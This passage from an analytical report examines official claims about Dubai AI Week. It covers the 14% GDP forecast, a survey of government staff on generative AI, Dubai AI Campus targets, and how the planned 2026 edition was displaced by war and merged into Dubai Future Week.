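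The forecast that AI will provide 14 percent of UAE GDP by 2030 is older and comes from outside the government. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI market to reach $46.33 billion by 2030* attributes it to PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, which estimated that AI could contribute $96 billion, or about 13.6 percent of GDP. PwC published that estimate in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. It didn't account for generative AI as people now use it, so it could as easily be too low as too high. PwC was also one of the week's "knowledge partners".

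The forecast became firmer as officials repeated it. In a foreword for Dubai Future Foundation (2025), the foundation's chief executive, Khalfan Belhoul, wrote of AI "potentially contributing nearly 14%" of GDP. The outcomes document says that the UAE's investments in AI "are expected to" contribute 14 percent, without naming a source. The State of AI launch statement calls up to 14 percent a "national goal". Neither a forecast nor a goal is evidence that a policy is working.

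The date changed in another borrowed figure. TRENDS Research & Advisory (2025), a think tank, projected that the UAE's AI market would reach $46.33 billion by 2030, but the announcement of the Dubai AI Festival gave the same amount for 2033.

### The survey of government employees

The week's other much-quoted figure came from the survey of government staff by Shaer and colleagues, in which about 97 percent of respondents who used generative AI reported at least one benefit in their own work, most often saving time. Dubai Media Office made a broader claim in its closing statement, reporting that 97 percent of employees believed generative AI had a positive impact on government operations.

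That wording leaves out the 36 percent of respondents who had never used generative AI or did not know what it was. If 97 percent of the remaining 64 percent saw a benefit, they made up about 62 percent of all respondents. Entrepreneur Middle East's *ICYMI* correctly limited the figure to users, but still described it as their view of the effect on government, which was the subject of a separate survey question. The chart for that question shows that 87 percent expected generative AI to benefit government operations, 51 percent significantly and 36 percent somewhat. The report's summary puts the share who were optimistic about the effect on government operations at 94 percent, without explaining the difference.

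The researchers invited 47 government bodies to take part, and 34 confirmed that they had sent out the online questionnaire. The survey received 2,480 responses, of which 1,531 were complete. Total responses equaled about 4 percent of the government's 59,673 employees. The researchers point out that many of those employees rarely use a computer at work, so the survey reached a larger share of likely users. But employees chose whether to answer, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so.

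The answers were also fairly old by April 2025. According to the methods section, the survey opened on 23 October 2023 and ran for eight months, but the summary describes three stages between November 2023 and November 2024. Most of the answers may therefore describe the tools of late 2023 and early 2024.

Some less publicised results were more useful for policy. About 63 percent of users had received no training but wanted it, and 59 percent did not know of any guidelines on AI ethics. Forty percent had encountered inaccurate outputs at work. The survey predates the AI policy and the 2026 training programme, so repeating it could show whether either made a difference. In October 2025 the government's human resources department began a new study with the American University in Dubai to assess whether employees are ready to use generative AI (Gulf Today, *Dubai study to find out how ready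 govt staff are for AI*, 2025). If it repeats the earlier questions on training and ethics, it could provide that comparison.

### Did Dubai AI Campus meet its targets?

Dubai AI Campus is a rare case where a forecast can be compared with a later result. A month before AI Week, Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI Festival returns for highly anticipated second edition* gave projections for the campus in 2028. On 26 October 2026, at the next festival, Arif Amiri, chief executive of the DIFC Authority, presented the campus's progress to Sheikh Hamdan. Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026) reported that the campus had passed its original targets for companies and investment two years early.

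| Measure | Projection for 2028 (March 2025) | Reported in October 2026 | Do the figures confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | over 500 | over 500 | Yes, on the officials' count |
| Jobs | more than 3,000 | over 2,000 | No |
| Investment | $300 million | over AED 1 billion (about $272 million) | No |
| Floor space | over 100,000 square feet | a new building of 100,000 square feet, at the planning stage | No |

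The published figures support only the company target, though the wording changed. The projection was that the campus would "host" over 500 companies, while the October figure counts companies it had attracted since opening in May 2024, some of which may have closed or moved away. Sky News Arabia's *"دبي المالي العالمي" يستهدف الوصول إلى 1000 شركة للذكاء الاصطناعي بحلول 2030* reported Amiri's statement that the campus had reached 500 companies two years ahead of schedule.

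The investment claim may still be true. Companies on the campus would need to have raised about AED 1.1 billion to reach $300 million, and "over AED 1 billion" could include that amount. The campus's original five-year plan may also have set a lower target than the projection published in March 2025. But the figures officials gave do not show that the campus has passed $300 million.

Officials did not claim to have met the jobs target. The campus reached 2,000 jobs in about 29 months, and at that rate it would pass 3,000 around the beginning of 2028, roughly on schedule. The companies average about four jobs each, whereas the projection implied six. Sheikh Hamdan has since approved new 2030 targets of more than 1,000 companies and 5,000 jobs.

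The available figures do not show whether Dubai AI Week contributed to this growth. The campus opened eleven months before the week, and in March 2025 its managers were already forecasting over 500 companies. The October totals run from May 2024 and do not separate companies that arrived before the week from those that arrived after it. Even a rise after April 2025 could have other causes, including worldwide investment in AI, the commercial licence for AI firms introduced under DUB.AI, and the campus's own recruitment. To measure the week's effect, officials would need to know how many companies first made contact there, how many of those opened an office, and how many would have come anyway.

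## What became of the second edition planned for April 2026?

The second Dubai AI Week did not take place in April 2026 as planned. A war with Iran began just over five weeks before the opening date. The Dubai AI Festival moved to October, and the AI Retreat became part of a broader event in November. Other parts of the programme seem to have no new date.

### The plan to double the week

As the first week closed in April 2025, Sheikh Hamdan ordered a second for April 2026 "with the goal of doubling all targets". Dubai Media Office reported that it would have 20 events and that the week would become a key annual event. He did not say which targets he meant, but 20 events is twice the ten held in 2025, which suggests that he wanted to double that year's results. That would mean about 60,000 participants, 1,400 speakers and 500 sessions. Doubling the organisers' 2025 forecast of 10,000 participants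 would give 20,000, fewer than they said had attended that year.

Around the same time, Sheikh Hamdan announced a conference for the 2026 week called "AI@70: Towards a Global Humanity". It was to mark 70 years since the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that named artificial intelligence and established it as a field. According to Dubai Media Office's *World's greatest AI thinkers to meet in Dubai in 2026*, DIFC would organise the conference with the advisory firm APCO, and Dartmouth would officially support it.

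AI@70 was to focus more on philosophy than engineering. Scientists, philosophers, artists and business leaders would write a research agenda on the ethical and social questions that AI raises. An incubator called the Humanity Lab would then develop new kinds of AI products at Dubai AI Campus. It would run for eight weeks, as long as the original workshop. Tobias Rees, a philosopher and the founder of Limn.AI, headed the steering committee. In Dubai Media Office's *Statements regarding Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed's directives to host the AI@70 conference*, Rees said that old distinctions between humans and technology, and between organism and machine, "no longer apply".

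The programme announced in February 2026 was more modest. Dubai Media Office's *Second edition of Dubai AI Week 2026 to take place* gave the dates as 6 to 9 April, which made the event a day shorter than in 2025. Its six themes were society, governance, infrastructure, sustainability, knowledge and health. The four named events were the AI Retreat, the Dubai Assembly for AI, the Dubai AI Festival and Machines Can See. The announcement also listed meetings for developers and for Chief AI Officers from government and business. It did not mention AI@70, the target of 20 events or any attendance forecast.

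The same announcement raised one of the figures for 2025, from more than 250 sessions, panels and workshops in the closing statement to more than 500 "sessions and activations". "Activation" is a marketing term that can mean a stand or a demonstration, so the two figures probably cover different things.

Middle East AI News' *Dubai AI Week 2026 to convene government and tech leaders* gave firm dates for only two events, the Dubai AI Festival and Machines Can See, both on 7 and 8 April. Dates for the Retreat, the Assembly and the Global Prompt Engineering Championship were still to be confirmed. The festival's plans were the most advanced. DIFC had already decided to move it to the larger Dubai World Trade Centre and expected over 20,000 people, twice the 2025 figure, according to Middle East AI News' *Dubai AI Festival to take place during Dubai AI Week 2026*.

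### The war and the conference calendar

The war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran attacked the UAE as well as other countries in the region. The missile strikes were still going on when Bloomberg published *Dubai Crypto Event Token2049 Postponed as Iran War Continues* (2026) on 13 March. The Block's *TOKEN2049 Dubai moved to 2027 amid heightened security risks in UAE* (2026) cited news reports of missiles and drones aimed at Dubai International Airport and the financial district, followed by airspace closures and evacuations. An AI week with foreign speakers and delegations could hardly go ahead without reliable flights.

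Other organisers were already postponing their events. TOKEN2049, a cryptocurrency conference that had drawn around 15,000 people to Dubai in 2025, moved from April 2026 to April 2027. The AIM Congress in Dubai moved from April to September, according to Semafor's *Major Gulf events canceled over Iran war* (2026). Art Dubai moved from April to May and the Arabian Travel Market from May to August, according to The National's *Art Dubai 2026 shifts to May with more focused and flexible format* (2026).

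By 7 April, the day the AI festival was due to open, the war had disrupted 269 events across the Gulf. The UAE was the worst affected, with 17 cancellations and 50 postponements. These figures come from Northbourne Advisory, quoted in Skift's *Gulf Events Market Splits. Regional Attendees Push On, Western Delegates Pull Back*.

TOKEN2049 published a notice giving safety, international travel and logistics as its reasons. DFF and DCAI do not appear to have published anything similar about Dubai AI Week. The February announcement had referred readers to the week's website for more information, but at the end of August the site still showed the 2025 programme. The war is the likely cause, but this is an inference from the timing and from what other organisers said about the same month.

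The war explains why Dubai AI Week was not held in April, but it explains less well why DFF then combined the event with another of its conferences. Most of the other organisers chose a new date for the same event. DFF may have merged the two because a single event was easier to fill in a year when Western delegates were staying away, but officials presented the change as a natural development and did not mention the war.

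### The festival in October

The Dubai AI Festival took place at the World Trade Centre on 26 and 27 October. Al Bayan called it the third edition, as Middle East AI News had called the festival planned for April, so this was the postponed event and not an additional one. Dubai AI Campus again organised it with the AI minister's office. Sheikh Hamdan toured stands run by Amazon Web Services, Alibaba Cloud, the voice-software company ElevenLabs and Linkerbot, which makes robotic hands.

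Al Bayan reported over 20,000 participants from more than 100 countries, with over 150 speakers, 500 investors and 200 exhibitors. The April plan had the same numbers of participants, investors and exhibitors, but over 200 speakers and more than 120 countries. The attendance figure is more likely to be an expected total than a count, because Al Bayan published it on the first afternoon and it matches a forecast made in 2025. If it is right, the festival doubled in size, as Sheikh Hamdan had wanted the whole week to do.

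The Dubai AI Festival had its own organiser, tickets and sponsors, so it could easily join or leave the shared week. By then, its link to Dubai AI Week was mostly the week's logo, which was still on the festival's website in October. The logo may have been left over, since the site also had "Register for 2025" buttons.

### Dubai Future Week in November

On 1 September DFF announced Dubai Future Week, to run from 18 to 21 November at Emirates Towers and the Museum of the Future. Dubai Media Office's *Under Hamdan bin Mohammed's directives, Dubai Future Week to be held* said the week would build on Dubai AI Week and the Dubai Future Forum, the foundation's foresight conference, and bring their communities together on a "broader, connected platform".

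AI was only one of its subjects, along with healthcare, sport, energy, space and several others. The programme had five tracks, on how people will live, think, innovate, feel and do business. AI came up most directly in the thinking track, which covered AI's effects on education and on how people judge information. The innovation track was about who controls technology, who benefits from it and how governments can keep up with it.

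The AI Retreat still took place, as a closed meeting on the first day. *Dubai asks what happens the day after AI becomes normal* (Pereira, 2026) describes it more fully than the government described the 2025 retreat. Khalfan Belhoul, DFF's chief executive, asked officials what would give Dubai an advantage once everyone had good models and infrastructure, and who the customer would be when AI agents trade with each other. He also warned that AI will start to build and improve itself. He said Dubai accepts that mistakes will happen and uses regulatory sandboxes to test quickly while protecting people.

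Younus Al Nasser, who heads Dubai's data and statistics agency, described how a woman moving to Dubai now has to go to separate providers for her visa, banking, car and phone. In future, he said, she would make a single request and the city would arrange everything. He also asked why an AI agent, which has no preferences of its own, would choose Dubai over another city. The officials left with questions to discuss with their teams and bring back to the next Dubai Future Week, a much smaller commitment than the ten initiatives the 2025 retreat was supposed to launch.

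Dubai Future Week also had an AED 1 million AI competition, called AI Grandmaster in English and the International AI Challenge in Arabic. Emirates 24/7's *Dubai Future Week to bring global AI and robotics talent to Dubai* (2026) described it as a "showdown" within a larger set of AI and robotics contests. Its prize money and number of finalists resembled those of the Global Prompt Engineering Championship, but it divided the prize differently.

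According to Dubai Media Office, the championship's four categories shared the prize money in 2025, and the entrants chose the 24 finalists by voting among themselves. In 2026 more than 20 people competed for a single prize. Samin Yaser, a YouTuber from New York, won it (Christou, 2026, *Dh1 million Dubai AI challenge winner 'speechless' when prompted to discuss triumph*). The contest's new name also left out "prompt engineering", so it no longer described a test of that one skill.

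### The events that did not reappear

Machines Can See had been due in Dubai on 7 and 8 April. It was one of two summits that its organiser, Polynome, had planned for 2026, according to Zawya's *Machines Can Think 2026 launches in Abu Dhabi*. The other, Machines Can Think, went ahead in Abu Dhabi in January, before the war, with a keynote by the AI researcher Yann LeCun on systems that can reason towards goals. Gulf Today's *Two-day summit focused on applied AI* (2026) names the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence as its co-host. There is no sign that Polynome held the Dubai summit later in the year or set a new date for it.

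It is less clear what happened to the Dubai Assembly for AI. The September announcement of Dubai Future Week does not mention it, although the new event used the same complex and offered similar workshops and exhibitions. DFF may have absorbed the Assembly into the new event without keeping its name.

AI@70 does not seem to have taken place in Dubai either. Dartmouth held its own anniversary conference, "AI at 70: What Must Remain Human?", on its campus from 29 to 31 October. Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference* lists the event's main questions, including where AI should never replace human judgement and who is accountable when AI fails. These are close to the ones planned for Dubai.

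Dartmouth's *All Signature Events* lists anniversary events in California and one planned for New York, but none in Dubai. The war may not fully explain this, because the Dubai organisers had already left AI@70 out of the programme they announced in February.

### How close did it come to doubling?

Dubai Future Week attracted over 25,000 visitors and participants, according to Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد يوجه بتنظيم الدورة القادمة لأسبوع دبي للمستقبل 2027* (2026). The table compares the official figures for Dubai Future Week and Dubai AI Week 2025.

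| Measure | Dubai AI Week 2025 | Double the 2025 figure | Dubai Future Week 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main events | 10 | 20 | 8 "platforms" |
| Participants | over 30,000 | 60,000 | over 25,000, including visitors |
| Speakers | over 700 | 1,400 | over 100 |
| Sessions and workshops | over 250 | 500 | over 70 sessions and 30 workshops |
| Agreements | over 30, including initiatives and partnerships | 60 | 12 partnership agreements |

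Dubai Future Week was smaller than the 2025 week on every measure. The number of speakers fell the most, to about a seventh of the 2025 total. The two events are only partly comparable, though, because their programmes differed. The 2025 figures include the festival, Machines Can See and 10,000 school pupils. The 2026 figures include people who came for things other than AI, such as an exhibition of more than 100 student and research projects, a robotics final between ten university teams and a startup contest run with the television programme Shark Tank Dubai.

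Adding the October festival makes the comparison a little fairer. Reported attendance at the two 2026 events totals about 45,000, compared with roughly 38,100 for the 2025 events counted the same way. That would be growth of less than a fifth, and it relies on the festival's doubtful figure of 20,000.

In September DFF expected Dubai Future Week to draw more than 10,000 participants, whom it described as inventors, investors, policymakers and other specialists. Emarat Al Youm's *10 آلاف مشارك في أسبوع دبي للمستقبل* (2026) gave the same number as the event opened. Three days later the total was 25,000 "visitors and participants", a wider group that could include members of the public who came to see an exhibition. The Assembly's attendance figure had also come to cover a wider group in 2025.

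At the close, Sheikh Hamdan ordered that the next Dubai Future Week run from 17 to 21 November 2027, a day longer than the previous one. Officials do not appear to have scheduled a separate Dubai AI Week, but they have not announced its end.
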